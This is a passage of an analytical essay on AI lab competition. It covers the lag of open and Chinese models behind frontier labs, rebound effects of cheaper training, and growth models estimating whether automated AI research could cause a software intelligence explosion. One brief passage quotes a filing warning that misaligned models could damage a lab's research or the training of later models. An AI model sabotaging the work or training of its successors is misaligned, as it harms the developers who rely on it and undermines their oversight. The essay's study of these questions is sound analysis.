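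The estimated lag also depends on the index. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) puts Kimi K3 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on an index that gives 58% of its weight to agents and short coding problems, and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch AI's broader index. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Kimi K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

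All these figures give the age of the closed model that a follower has just matched, not the time the follower will need to match today's best model. scaling01 estimated that Moonshot would take about 8.6 months to reach the level of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. Leaders may also have stronger models that nobody outside can test. Anthropic's staff could use a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February, six weeks before the announcement.

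Whether the lag is shrinking depends on how one measures it. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) reports that open models took 8.5 months to match the first leading reasoning model and 4.8 months to match the first leading model that worked as an agent. The 17-benchmark analysis, which counts every score threshold that an open model crosses, shows a gap that has grown since January 2025. Both results can be right if followers copy the first version of an idea quickly but then fall behind as the leaders develop it.

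Even eight to ten months is less than the 1.3 years that the calculation gives a follower with $50 million. One possible reason is that the strongest followers have more money. With $150 million and a fivefold saving, the wait would be about three months. Another is that many leading models, including most of Anthropic's in 2026, cost far less than $1 billion to train. A follower with $50 million and a fivefold saving could match a $160 million run immediately. But money doesn't explain every lag. Amazon's best open model was three months further behind than Moonshot's, although Amazon can spend many times more.

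### Whether a follower can overtake

Copying can bring a follower close to the frontier but rarely past it. A model trained on another model's outputs learns mostly what that model can already do, and the leader can also use any published method. To get ahead, a follower must make its own discoveries, which takes compute.

Denain and Wu examined whether followers spend most of their research compute on final training runs, as they would if imitation removed the need for exploration. MiniMax put a larger share into final runs than OpenAI, but mostly because of its video models, and Z.ai's share was close to OpenAI's. Three companies are too few to be conclusive, but neither follower seems to have avoided most of the cost of exploration.

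In absolute terms, OpenAI spent about fifteen times as much on research compute outside final training runs in 2024 as MiniMax and Z.ai together spent in their own one-year periods. This spending pays for more tests of new ideas, including the large tests that reveal improvements whose benefits grow with scale. Google and OpenAI developed modern Transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. DeepSeek has also contributed original methods, including GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that uses less compute, but leading labs can adopt those methods too.

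A follower can still lead in one area. Kimi K3 took first place in a public contest for building web pages, even though it was months behind on mathematics. A general lead is much harder to win with a tenth of the compute. Epoch AI thinks export controls will probably stop Chinese labs from narrowing the gap much in the next two or three years, though it doesn't rule out a breakthrough by a smaller lab. A rival with comparable compute is a greater threat to the leader, as when Anthropic overtook OpenAI in revenue.

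### What a few months are worth

A lead of a few months is worth most for tasks that only the newest models can do. Once an open model can do a task well enough, other companies can host it and compete on price. Mozilla found that an open model scored two points below Claude Fable 5 on a widely used index, at 30% of the list price. Mozilla's technology chief told Axios that cheaper models are good enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less (*AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*, 2026).

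Customers have nevertheless kept paying the leaders, partly because benchmarks miss things that matter in daily work. Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 on the tests that Cloutier and colleagues assembled, but their own firm, SemiAnalysis, still preferred Fable. They credit both the model and the products Anthropic built around it. Timing also mattered. Within five months of Claude Opus 4.5's release in November 2025, an open model matched it on their tests, but by then Anthropic had newer models to sell, and its revenue kept rising.

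Anthropic's accounts give a rough idea of how much revenue a lead must protect to cover the cost of research. In the first half of 2026, the company had about $13.9 billion of revenue left after paying to serve its customers, and it spent about $6.5 billion of that on research compute. If Anthropic had stopped its research, open models would have caught up within months and pushed its prices down. Not counting salaries, the research therefore paid for itself if staying ahead protected at least 47% of the $13.9 billion. This seems likely while open models sell at a large discount and customers still choose Claude, but the threshold rises if growth slows or research costs climb.

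The lead also has to last as long as Anthropic's compute commitments, about half of which fall due between late 2027 and the end of 2030. At the measured lags, followers will match today's best models well before the last of those payments is due. Anthropic can cover the payments only if it keeps releasing models that customers prefer to the cheaper copies.

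## Why a lab cuts costs that keep rivals out

If high training costs protect the leading labs, a leader that makes training cheaper seems to weaken its own protection. DeepMind did something similar in 2022, when it published its Chinchilla results for every rival to use.

Cutting the cost of training weakens a lab's advantage over rivals less than it seems to. A lab that finds a cheaper method immediately gets more from its own money, while its rivals benefit only when they learn of the method or find it themselves. Even after every lab has the method, the one with the most compute can do the most with it.

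### Access and performance

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, set out what happens once a saving has spread. They look at how much performance a dollar of training buys, which depends on chips as well as methods:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here i is the investment in dollars, f_h converts dollars into arithmetic operations, and f_a converts operations into performance, p. Cheaper chips improve f_h and better algorithms improve f_a. Either improvement has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys a better model, so the best-funded developers reach levels of performance that no one has reached before.

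The access effect can be very large. Training a program to classify images with 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. But Pilz and colleagues point out that the ranking of developers need not change. As efficiency improves, a large investor reaches a new capability first, then a company with a moderate budget does, and eventually an individual can afford it. By then the large investor has moved on to capabilities that nobody else can reach.

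A small example separates the two effects. Suppose a leader can afford 10 units of compute and a follower 1, and a new method makes training four times as efficient. Their effective compute depends on who has the method:

| Who has the method | Leader | Follower | Ratio | Does the follower reach a threshold of 4? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 | 1 | 10 to 1 | No |
| Leader only | 40 | 1 | 40 to 1 | No |
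| Both | 40 | 4 | 10 to 1 | Yes |
| Follower only | 10 | 4 | 2.5 to 1 | Yes |

If the leader keeps the method secret, its advantage grows to 40 to 1. If the method spreads, the ratio returns to 10 to 1, but the follower can now build products that need up to 4 units. The leader has to share the customers for those products, but it can also sell products that need between 10 and 40 units, which nobody could make before.

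The leader would not be safer if it stopped looking for savings. The method raises the leader's ratio from 10 to 40 if the follower lacks it, and from 2.5 to 10 if the follower has it. The leader might still wish nobody had found the method if most of its sales were of products that need 4 units or less. But it can't stop others from looking, and a lab short of chips, as DeepSeek was, has a strong reason to look.

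All this assumes that more effective compute keeps making a model more useful, but Pilz and colleagues describe cases where the gains are uneven. Sometimes a small increase in compute lets a model do something new, and the leader is briefly the only one selling that capability. Sometimes performance reaches a ceiling. For example, programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so further spending gained the leaders almost nothing while everyone else caught up. In direct contests such as financial trading or litigation, a slight edge can be worth a great deal.

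A leader can also turn an early technical advantage into a commercial one, for example by building its model into products customers already use. Anthropic spent over $3 billion on marketing in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic's S-1 embodies all the contradictions of the AI boom* (Garfinkle, 2026). Such spending may keep customers after the models have become hard to tell apart.

### Where the savings go

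In January 2025 investors had to decide how cheaper training would affect chipmakers. DeepSeek's R1 rivalled OpenAI's o1 on important benchmarks and was about 27 times cheaper, according to *DeepSeek made it even harder for US AI companies*. On 27 January Nvidia lost a record $600 billion in market value.

Amodei replied within days in an essay called "On DeepSeek and Export Controls". It attributes savings to changes in a model's design, more efficient ways of running it on the same hardware, and new generations of chips (quoted in Willison, 2025). Amodei expected labs' savings to be "poured back into making even smarter models for the same huge cost" (quoted in the podcast episode *On DeepSeek and Export Controls by Dario Amodei*).

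Amodei predicted both effects in an interview with ChinaTalk soon afterwards, saying that several developers would produce models of R1's quality very cheaply and that several, probably including DeepSeek, would spend much more on stronger ones. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China’s Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important* summarises the essay as saying that American labs would reproduce DeepSeek's efficiencies and use them on a larger stock of chips to regain the lead. The table covers this case in the row where both labs have the method. Amodei was arguing for export controls that would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, so what labs have spent since is better evidence than the essay.

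Total spending has risen steeply. Anthropic's compute bill has grown about fourfold a year, and rents for H100 chips rose during 2026, which one would not expect if efficiency had reduced demand. The cost of individual training runs seems to have grown much less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in 2024, cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, according to a passage of the essay quoted in *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*. Most Claude models of 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, which would cost about $160 million at the prices assumed earlier. Anthropic therefore put much of the new money into experiments, other research and serving customers. Amodei was right that labs would not spend less, but bigger final runs were only part of the reason.

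Economists call this the rebound effect, the part of an expected saving that disappears because people use more of whatever has become cheaper. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, which is a rebound of more than 100%. Amodei's phrase describes a rebound of exactly 100%, since the lab spends what it had planned and gets a better model.

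How large a rebound to expect depends on how the value of a model grows with effective compute. Suppose a lab spends x dollars on compute with efficiency a, so that its effective compute is a × x, and chooses x to make the model's value minus its cost as large as possible. For three possible value curves, a fourfold gain in efficiency changes the best level of spending as follows:

| Value of the model | What the curve means | Best spending after a fourfold gain |
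|---|---|---|
| v × √(a × x) | Four times the effective compute doubles the value | Four times as much |
| v × ln(a × x) | Each doubling of effective compute adds the same value | Unchanged |
| v × (1 − (a × x)^−0.178) | Value approaches a ceiling as loss approaches its floor | 19% less |

The logarithmic curve gives Amodei's result. With the square-root curve, efficiency raises total spending, as Jevons found with coal. With a curve that has a ceiling, efficiency leads the lab to spend less, because the remaining gains shrink as it nears the ceiling. In each formula, v is the size of the market, and a growing market raises spending regardless of efficiency.

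The labs' revenue more than quadrupled in 2025 and lenders became willing to finance them, so their compute bills would probably have grown even if training had not become cheaper. The spending record fits a rebound of 100% or more, but it can't show how much of the increase was caused by efficiency gains.

Reinvestment on this scale is awkward for shareholders, because little of the saving becomes profit if a lab spends all of it on its next model while followers get the previous one cheaply. *DeepSeek made it even harder for US AI companies* describes Amodei's essay as having worrying implications for Anthropic and OpenAI. So far the results are mixed. Mowshowitz calls Anthropic profitable, with a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion for the first half of 2026 and an adjusted operating margin of 11% in the third quarter. Without the adjustments, Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million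 that quarter, as Rijo reported.

### Whether extra compute keeps its value

If the value of a better model does have a ceiling, reinvestment eventually stops paying. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that diminishing returns will bring rich and poor developers together. They compare a leader that raises its training budget 3.6-fold a year with a developer that always spends $1,000 per model. Both benefit from chips that improve 1.4-fold a year and methods that improve 2.8-fold. Effective compute therefore grows about fourfold a year even for the developer on $1,000, and fourteenfold for the leader. The gap in loss between their models is

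ΔL = A × C_meek^−α − A × C_leader^−α

where C is effective compute, A is 1,070 and α is 0.155. Both terms shrink towards zero as compute grows, so the gap must eventually shrink too. With their values it develops like this:

| Years since both spent $1,000 | Leader's budget per model | Other developer's budget | Gap in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | $70,000 | $1,000 | 0.20 |
| 10 | $340 million | $1,000 | 0.09 |
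| 15 | $200 billion | $1,000 | 0.03 |

The gap is widest after 3.3 years and then narrows, even though the leader outspends the other by a larger multiple every year. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that more capital alone may not be enough to keep a large advantage in the long run.

A gap of 0.09 is three times the predicted difference between DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla, and Chinchilla scored over seven points higher than Gopher on MMLU. By that comparison, the leader still has a clearly better model after ten years, so the long run here means more than a decade. Real followers have far more than $1,000, which brings them closer to the leader.

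The result also depends on every developer getting the new algorithms. If the developer with $1,000 got cheaper chips but not the new algorithms, the gap after ten years would be 0.49 instead of 0.09. Diminishing returns therefore erode a leader's advantage much less if it can keep its algorithms secret.

Gundlach and colleagues found only partial support for their argument in the data. The gap on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, had narrowed a great deal between the best model available for 50 cents to $1 per million tokens and the best at any price. But when they compared models by number of parameters, the gap seemed constant or even growing. They were also unsure whether their argument holds for reinforcement learning and synthetic data, which let a model learn things that are not in human text.

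Scores on a test with a maximum must eventually level off, whether or not models keep becoming more useful, so they can make returns look as if they are running out. *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (2025) estimates that a tenfold increase in compute now adds only one or two percentage points on MMLU-Pro, on a curve that levels off near 95%.

A year later, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson took up this problem with two colleagues at MIT in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026). They prove that on any measure with an upper limit, a developer with a fixed budget eventually catches up with one whose budget grows exponentially. On a measure without a limit, and with reasonably regular growth, the fixed-budget developer catches up only if performance rises more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. That is extremely slow, and few measures that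 people care about would qualify.

The same capability can be measured in both ways. Fogelson and colleagues imagine two software engineers who use AI agents. One checks the agent's work every few hours and wants each stretch to be correct. The success rate can't exceed 100%, so over time this engineer will notice less and less difference between an expensive model and a cheap one. The other wants the agent to work alone for as long as possible without too many errors, and a better model can always work longer.

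If errors fall in proportion to the part of the loss above its floor, a model with ten times the effective compute makes about 30% fewer of them, whatever the starting level. It fails at 7% of steps when the cheaper model fails at 10%, and at 0.7% when the cheaper model fails at 1%. Even the smaller gap matters in a long job. If a job has 100 independent steps and any mistake ruins it, a model with a 1% error rate succeeds 37% of the time, and one with a 0.7% error rate succeeds 50% of the time.

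Fogelson and colleagues expect cheap models to be enough in some fields and expensive ones to dominate in others. A lab whose customers mainly want agents for long tasks has good reason to reinvest its savings.

### What labs publish and what they guard

Labs can slow the spread of a method by not describing it. OpenAI published details of GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms in 2019, but its 2023 report on GPT-4 contained almost no such details. Pilz and colleagues attribute the growing reluctance to publish to competition and fears of misuse, two motives that are hard for outsiders to separate. They thought that by 2023 efficiency gains were spreading mainly through employees who changed companies.

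Hardware can be another private advantage. Google, Meta and Amazon design their own chips, and Pilz and colleagues expect the companies' own teams to get them earlier and pay less for them than outside customers do. So a rival that knows every detail of the training method may still pay more to use it.

Anthropic's terms of use bar customers from using Claude's answers to train competing models, to stop them from copying the results of its training without knowing the method. Secrecy about training doesn't prevent this, because anyone with an account can collect answers.

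Some labs give their models away. Meta released the weights of Llama 2 in July 2023 for research and commercial use, giving up control over how people used the model and most of the chance to charge for it. A lab loses little revenue this way if its model isn't good enough to command a high price, but it would lose more if it had the best model. Giving a model away also puts pressure on the prices of labs with better models.

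A leader that uses a cheaper method in secret gets the 40-to-1 advantage in the example. If it shelved the method to keep training expensive, it would stay at 10 to 1, and fall to 2.5 to 1 if the follower then found the method. A lab might still delay publication, or hold back a cheap model that would compete with its expensive one. Outsiders would struggle to detect either, because they can't easily tell that a lab is withholding something they have never heard of.

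Anthropic spent about 60% of its revenue on serving customers in 2025, but only about 15% in the first half of 2026. Cheaper inference may not explain the whole drop, because the two figures may use different accounting and customers may have moved to models with higher margins. But Anthropic evidently kept some of its savings, and research compute was its largest use for the money.

### The race to automate research

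AI systems that do research give a lab another reason to want efficiency. Pilz and colleagues noted in 2023 that if models became good enough to improve chips or algorithms, large investors could use more and better automated workers for this and extend their lead. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's staff first wrote code themselves, then copied short pieces from chatbots, and now use agents that run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. In the next stage, which Anthropic calls "closing the loop" and does not date, agents would be able to build and train models themselves.

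In Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's prospectus, closing the loop on AI self-improvement is the core of the business plan, and Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't succeed. This is his paraphrase, and it is stronger than a warning that Anthropic could fall behind if a competitor automated research first.

The filing passages quoted in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) support a narrower claim. In them, Anthropic says its models produce more and more of its code and "increasingly perform our research". It says this to warn that misaligned models could damage its work or the training of later models, not to warn about competitors. The quotation is good evidence that Anthropic is automating its research, but the evidence that it fears losing the race comes from Mowshowitz's summary.

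The fear is reasonable in any case, because a leader can keep its advantage even if every method leaks. Suppose the leader in the earlier example finds a new fourfold saving every year, and the follower learns of each one a year later. The leader stays one method ahead, with 40 times the follower's effective compute. If automated research let the leader find one every six months while leaks still took a year, it would be two methods ahead, with 160 times the follower's effective compute.

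## The argument that efficiency gains speed up self-improvement

A method that reduces the compute needed to run AI also lets the same chips run more automated researchers, which may then find the next method sooner. In this self-improvement loop, AI systems improve AI, and the improved systems do the next round of work. If the loop kept accelerating progress without any growth in physical compute, the result would be a software intelligence explosion. A lab could then advance very quickly without buying more chips, so the cost of compute would limit it much less.

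*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* quotes the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that once a machine could design better machines, "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) traces the argument through early work by Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, and lists the AI researcher François Chollet among the critics who expect diminishing returns to prevent an intelligence explosion.

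Part of the disagreement is about what "recursive self-improvement" means. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, points out that some people use the term for any feedback from AI to AI research. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for AI that needs no human help. Anthropic uses it for a system that designs and develops its own successor autonomously, and says that AI has not reached that point. Some feedback clearly exists already, since labs use AI to write their code, but it is much less clear whether it can sustain an acceleration by itself.

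### From cheaper AI to faster research

The argument has four premises:

1. AI systems can do the work of AI researchers.
2. Efficiency gains let the same chips run more of these systems, or better ones.
3. The larger or better workforce finds further efficiency gains.
4. Each round adds more research capacity than the growing difficulty of new ideas uses up.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson set out a version of this argument in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They start from the point where AI can do every task in AI research and assume that the hardware stays fixed from then on.

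The workforce could number in the hundreds of thousands. In the earlier example, a cluster trains a model on 41 trillion tokens in twelve weeks. Inference takes a third as much computation per token as training, so the same chips could process about 17 million tokens a second if they only ran the model. That is enough for 1.2 million copies, each writing ten words a second. Chips use less of their capacity when generating text than in pretraining, so several hundred thousand copies is more realistic. Eth and Davidson reach a similar estimate for the compute used to train a frontier model.

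A copy may do less work than one researcher, though. The first systems that match human experts may need thousands of seconds of thinking for each second of an expert's, in which case ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people. Efficiency gains would raise that number, because a method that halves the compute needed for a piece of research doubles the amount of research the same chips can do.

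Whether efficiency gains speed up self-improvement depends on how fast new ideas get harder to find. Eth and Davidson illustrate this with a single AI researcher who writes one paper a month. Two papers double efficiency, so the same chips can then run two researchers. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the two researchers need 3 months for the next doubling, and the four researchers after that need 4.5 months. Progress slows even though the workforce keeps growing. If each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months, and progress speeds up.

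### The condition for acceleration

Economists have a standard formula for this contest between a growing workforce and harder problems. Charles Jones introduced it in 1995 to study productivity in the whole economy, and Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, apply it to software:

dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the efficiency of AI software, R is the research input at a given moment, and δ is a constant. The exponent λ accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only 1.5 times as fast, because some of them do the same work or wait for one another. The exponent β measures how much harder it gets to find new ideas as A grows. If β is 1, doubling A halves its growth rate for the same research input.

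Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, R is proportional to A. Substituting A for R and dividing both sides by A gives

growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ−β)

The growth rate rises with A if λ is greater than β, or in other words if r = λ/β is greater than 1. Each doubling then takes 2^(β(1−r)) times as long as the last. With β = 1, that factor is 0.87 at r = 1.2 and 1.15 at r = 0.8. The difference is small at first but becomes enormous, as a calculation with a first doubling of six months shows:

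| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time to 32× efficiency | Time to 1,000× | Time to 1,000,000× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.15 | 3.4 years | 10 years | 50 years |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 2.5 years | 5 years | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 0.87 | 1.9 years | 2.9 years | 3.6 years |

At r = 1.2, the formula gives infinitely many doublings in less than four years. Software has limits, so the formula can only apply before progress nears them. It also leaves out the delay between finding an idea and using the improved model, which has to be trained first.

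The ratio r, called the returns to software research, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. This makes it possible to estimate r while people still do the research. If efficiency and research input have both grown at steady rates, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of research input.

### Estimates of r

Computer chess has an unusually detailed record. Erdil and colleagues used the open-source chess program Stockfish, whose developers updated it frequently between 2013 and 2024, and measured how much less computing later versions needed to play equally well. Tadepalli lists their estimate of r alongside others, including two by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025), who used the number of published papers as a measure of research input:

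| Estimate | Field | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields, with adjustments | none | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision, with adjustments | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |

Only the range for language models is entirely above 1. Eth and Davidson drew on estimates from several fields, ranging from 0.8 for chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logical satisfiability problems. For algorithms in general, they got about 4 by dividing efficiency growth of 28% a year by growth of about 7% a year in programming jobs and computer science degrees, but they advise particular caution with that figure. Their range of 1 to 4 assumes that researchers get more compute every year, as they did in the past.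 With hardware held fixed, they lower the range to between 0.5 and 2.

Davidson and Thomas Houlden explain their central estimate step by step in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They begin with the efficiency of training image-recognition models, then adjust for what that measure leaves out and for how an intelligence explosion would differ from the past:

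| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting point: growth in training efficiency relative to growth in researchers | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also makes models more capable | 2.8 |
| Post-training brings further gains | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger machines with easy gains still to find | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse before AI can do all the research | 1.2 |

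The result depends most on the second row. Davidson and Houlden assume that training a model with twice the effective compute is as useful as having four times as many copies, so they count each doubling of effective compute as two doublings of software. They base this on small machine-learning experiments, which suggest a factor of 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggest 2.5. If greater capability brought no extra benefit, the same calculation would give 0.6 instead of 1.2, and progress would slow down.

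Davidson and Houlden also estimate r for inference efficiency alone, because counting better answers as extra copies is speculative. Gains in training efficiency only partly carry over to inference. Under the Chinchilla results, a method that cuts training compute fourfold without lowering quality allows a model with half the parameters, trained on half the text, so each token of inference takes half as much compute. This lowers the starting figure from 1.4 to about 1. Other inference savings, such as less precise number formats, bring it back up to between 1 and 2. But they do not apply the last three reductions in their main calculation to that range. Doing so would lower it to between 0.3 and 0.6. Their case for r above 1 under fixed hardware therefore needs capability gains as well as more efficient inference.

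An r above 1 is also not enough for progress to accelerate by itself while AI can help with only some of the research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham and eight other economists, therefore multiplies the returns to research by how much more research gets done when models improve, and by how much models improve when algorithms do. Progress can accelerate by itself only if the product is greater than 1. The paper calculates that this would require each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Reports of how much AI helps engineers suggest that the increase per point has been about 9% since coding agents appeared.

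On those figures, the loop has about 60% of the strength it needs for self-sustaining acceleration. The economists think the effect has been growing recently, so they don't rule out reaching that point soon. In a METR note, two of them call the calibration very loose and a first draft. It relies partly on engineers' reports of their own productivity, which are a weak measure of how much faster research gets done.

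### Capability and efficiency as separate conditions

In the growth formula, enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli objects that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. If the formula were right, a lab could also make up for any lack of ability in its AI by running more copies.

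Tadepalli's model, from October 2026, therefore divides research into tasks and gives AI two separate properties. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much work a unit of compute does on those tasks. This is an unusual boundary, because doing the same task better counts as efficiency and only doing new tasks counts as capability. Both improve with the general level of AI technology, A:

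capability: α = 1 − A^(−μ)

efficiency: ν = c × A^η

The share of tasks that only people can do shrinks at a rate determined by the exponent μ, and efficiency, ν, rises at a rate determined by η. The lab has a fixed number of human researchers, L, and a fixed amount of compute, Z, for running AI researchers. The AI workforce, measured as the number of people it would take to do the same work, is X = ν × Z, so doubling efficiency doubles the workforce without any new chips.

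The tasks are complements, which means that extra work on one only partly makes up for too little work on another. A lab can't replace all its testing with more coding, for example. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how far it can. At σ = 0 the lab needs the tasks in fixed proportions, and substitution gets easier as σ rises towards 1. Tadepalli shows that total research capacity can never exceed either of two ceilings:

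L + X

L × (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

Suppose a lab has 100 human researchers, and take Tadepalli's central value of 0.61 for σ. If AI can do half of the tasks, the lab can never do the work of more than about 590 researchers, even with unlimited AI labour, because people still have to do the other half. If AI can do 90% of the tasks, the ceiling rises to about 37,000, because the same 100 people can concentrate on a tenth of the work. Efficiency gains alone therefore can't raise the lab's output past the limit set by the tasks that people still have to do.

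Capability gains alone fail for a different reason. Suppose the lab's chips can run AI that does the work of 400 people. With its 100 human researchers, the lab can never do the work of more than 500, even if AI becomes able to do almost every task. Learning a new task doesn't add AI workers, so the existing ones have to spread across more of the work. Progress then slows because the problems keep getting harder while the workforce stays the same size.

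A software intelligence explosion needs both ceilings to rise fast enough:

efficiency returns: r_E = λη/β > 1

capability returns: r_C = λμ/((1−σ)β) > 1

The efficiency returns are the number of times the AI workforce doubles when cumulative research input doubles. The capability returns are the number of times the ceiling set by human tasks doubles for the same doubling of input. The lower of the two determines whether progress speeds up in the long run. In this model, AI never becomes able to do every task, but an explosion can still happen if the human share shrinks quickly enough.

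### The results with recent data

Tadepalli estimates the efficiency returns by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of research input. Efficiency grows by 0.92 log points a year (about 2.5-fold), the pooled rate described earlier. Research input grows by 0.86 log points a year (about 2.4-fold), based on staff numbers at frontier labs since late 2022. The ratio is 1.07, so each doubling of cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the twofold gain needed for the next doubling.

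Nobody has a full list of AI research tasks, so the share that AI can do is harder to measure. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. Since 2023 the horizon has doubled every 131 days. Tadepalli attributes 46% of its growth to software and the rest to more training compute, which would not grow in a software intelligence explosion. To convert longer tasks into a share of research, Tadepalli uses METR's collection of test tasks, where each doubling of the horizon lets models do about 60% of the working hours that were previously out of reach. Combining these figures gives capability returns of 3.45.

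Every input is uncertain, so Tadepalli drew random values for all of them 200,000 times:

| | Central estimate | Median of draws | 95% interval | Draws above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 2.01 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.99 | 0.44–2.21 | 49% |

Both conditions held in 49% of the draws, only the capability condition in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in 7%. These shares depend on the ranges sampled, which were chosen to cover the published evidence, and different ranges would give different shares. Tadepalli therefore warns against reading the 49% as the probability of a software intelligence explosion.

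The finding that efficiency is the likely bottleneck does not depend on exactly where each estimate lies relative to 1. Efficiency returns were the lower of the two in 80% of the draws. But the capability estimate is weakly supported. The 60% figure comes from the 15 tasks in the sample that take a person more than four hours, the longest of which takes 18.5 hours. Including all tasks longer than one hour would lower it to about 30%. METR's tasks also have automatic scoring and clear goals, unlike much research. If research contains many long, vague tasks that AI learns slowly, capability could be the bottleneck instead.

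There is no direct estimate of σ for AI and human researchers either. Tadepalli took the central value from a model of automation across the economy and let it vary between 0 and 0.83. That range includes many values below 0.61, which is one reason the median capability returns in the draws are so much lower than the central estimate.

The rate of efficiency progress matters most. Knowing it exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether both conditions hold, while knowing all the other inputs would remove 24%. In the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, an explosion never occurred. In the fifth with the fastest, it occurred 85% of the time. The published rates are far enough apart to give opposite answers, as dividing them by Tadepalli's low, central and high values for the growth of research input shows:

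| Yearly gain in efficiency | r_E if research input grows 1.9× a year | 2.4× a year | 3.2× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6× | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| 2× | 1.08 | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| 2.5× | 1.43 | 1.07 | 0.80 |
| 3× | 1.72 | 1.28 | 0.96 |
| 10× | 3.60 | 2.68 | 2.00 |

The evidence from loss suggests that training efficiency improves two- to threefold a year. If inference efficiency improves at the same rate, the central column gives returns between 0.81 and 1.28, so we can't tell from this evidence whether progress would speed up or slow down. Ho's guess of tenfold a year would put the returns well above 1, but it includes better data and gains in capability that may not reduce the compute needed for a given research task.

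Tadepalli's model includes only the inference compute that runs AI researchers. Testing ideas also takes compute, and a shortage of compute for experiments could hold back research no matter how many AI researchers a lab can run. Whitfill and Wu (2025) study that limit in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*

### Past research as a guide

All these estimates assume that AI researchers will get the same results from a given amount of effort as people did. It is also hard to decide whose effort to count. Erdil and colleagues note that a chess program may benefit from the work of its own developers or of everyone who writes game-playing programs. In a young field, the narrower group usually grows much faster than the broader one.

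This choice greatly affects the estimate for AI labs. Their staff have grown about 2.4-fold a year, while research and engineering staff across the sector have grown by only about 23% a year, according to Tadepalli. Dividing the same efficiency growth by the slower figure would raise the efficiency returns from 1.07 to about 4.4. The labs use ideas from outside, so counting only their own staff probably leaves out some of the effort behind their progress and makes r look too low. Counting everyone in the sector, however, would include many people whose work never affects frontier models.

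The figures also cover different periods. Tadepalli's figure for staff growth covers the years since late 2022, while three of the four efficiency estimates reach back to 2012. If labs hired faster in recent years but efficiency improved at its old pace, the long-run returns would be higher than 1.07. They would also be higher if recent hires have yet to produce results, because research input already includes these hires but measured efficiency does not yet reflect their work.

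Erdil and colleagues found a more basic problem. In many of the cases they describe, a formula that included research effort did not fit the data significantly better than one in which effort had no effect. Effort and efficiency both tend to rise steadily and are hard to separate, so this result doesn't show that research is useless. But we often can't tell from the historical record how progress would respond to a sudden thousandfold increase in researchers.

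Past researchers also had more compute every year. Davidson and Houlden reduce r by a quarter because experiment compute would stop growing. The same reduction would lower Tadepalli's efficiency returns from 1.07 to 0.80. The size of the reduction is a judgement, but a cut of only 7% would take the central estimate below the threshold of 1.

History might also understate what AI could do. The time horizon covers only tasks that people can do, and Tadepalli counts better-than-human work on those tasks as efficiency. If an AI chose research directions much better than any person does, it could produce advances that no number of ordinary researchers would find. Tadepalli acknowledges that the model leaves out an explosion driven by such superhuman judgement, which other forecasts treat as central.

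### Duplicated effort

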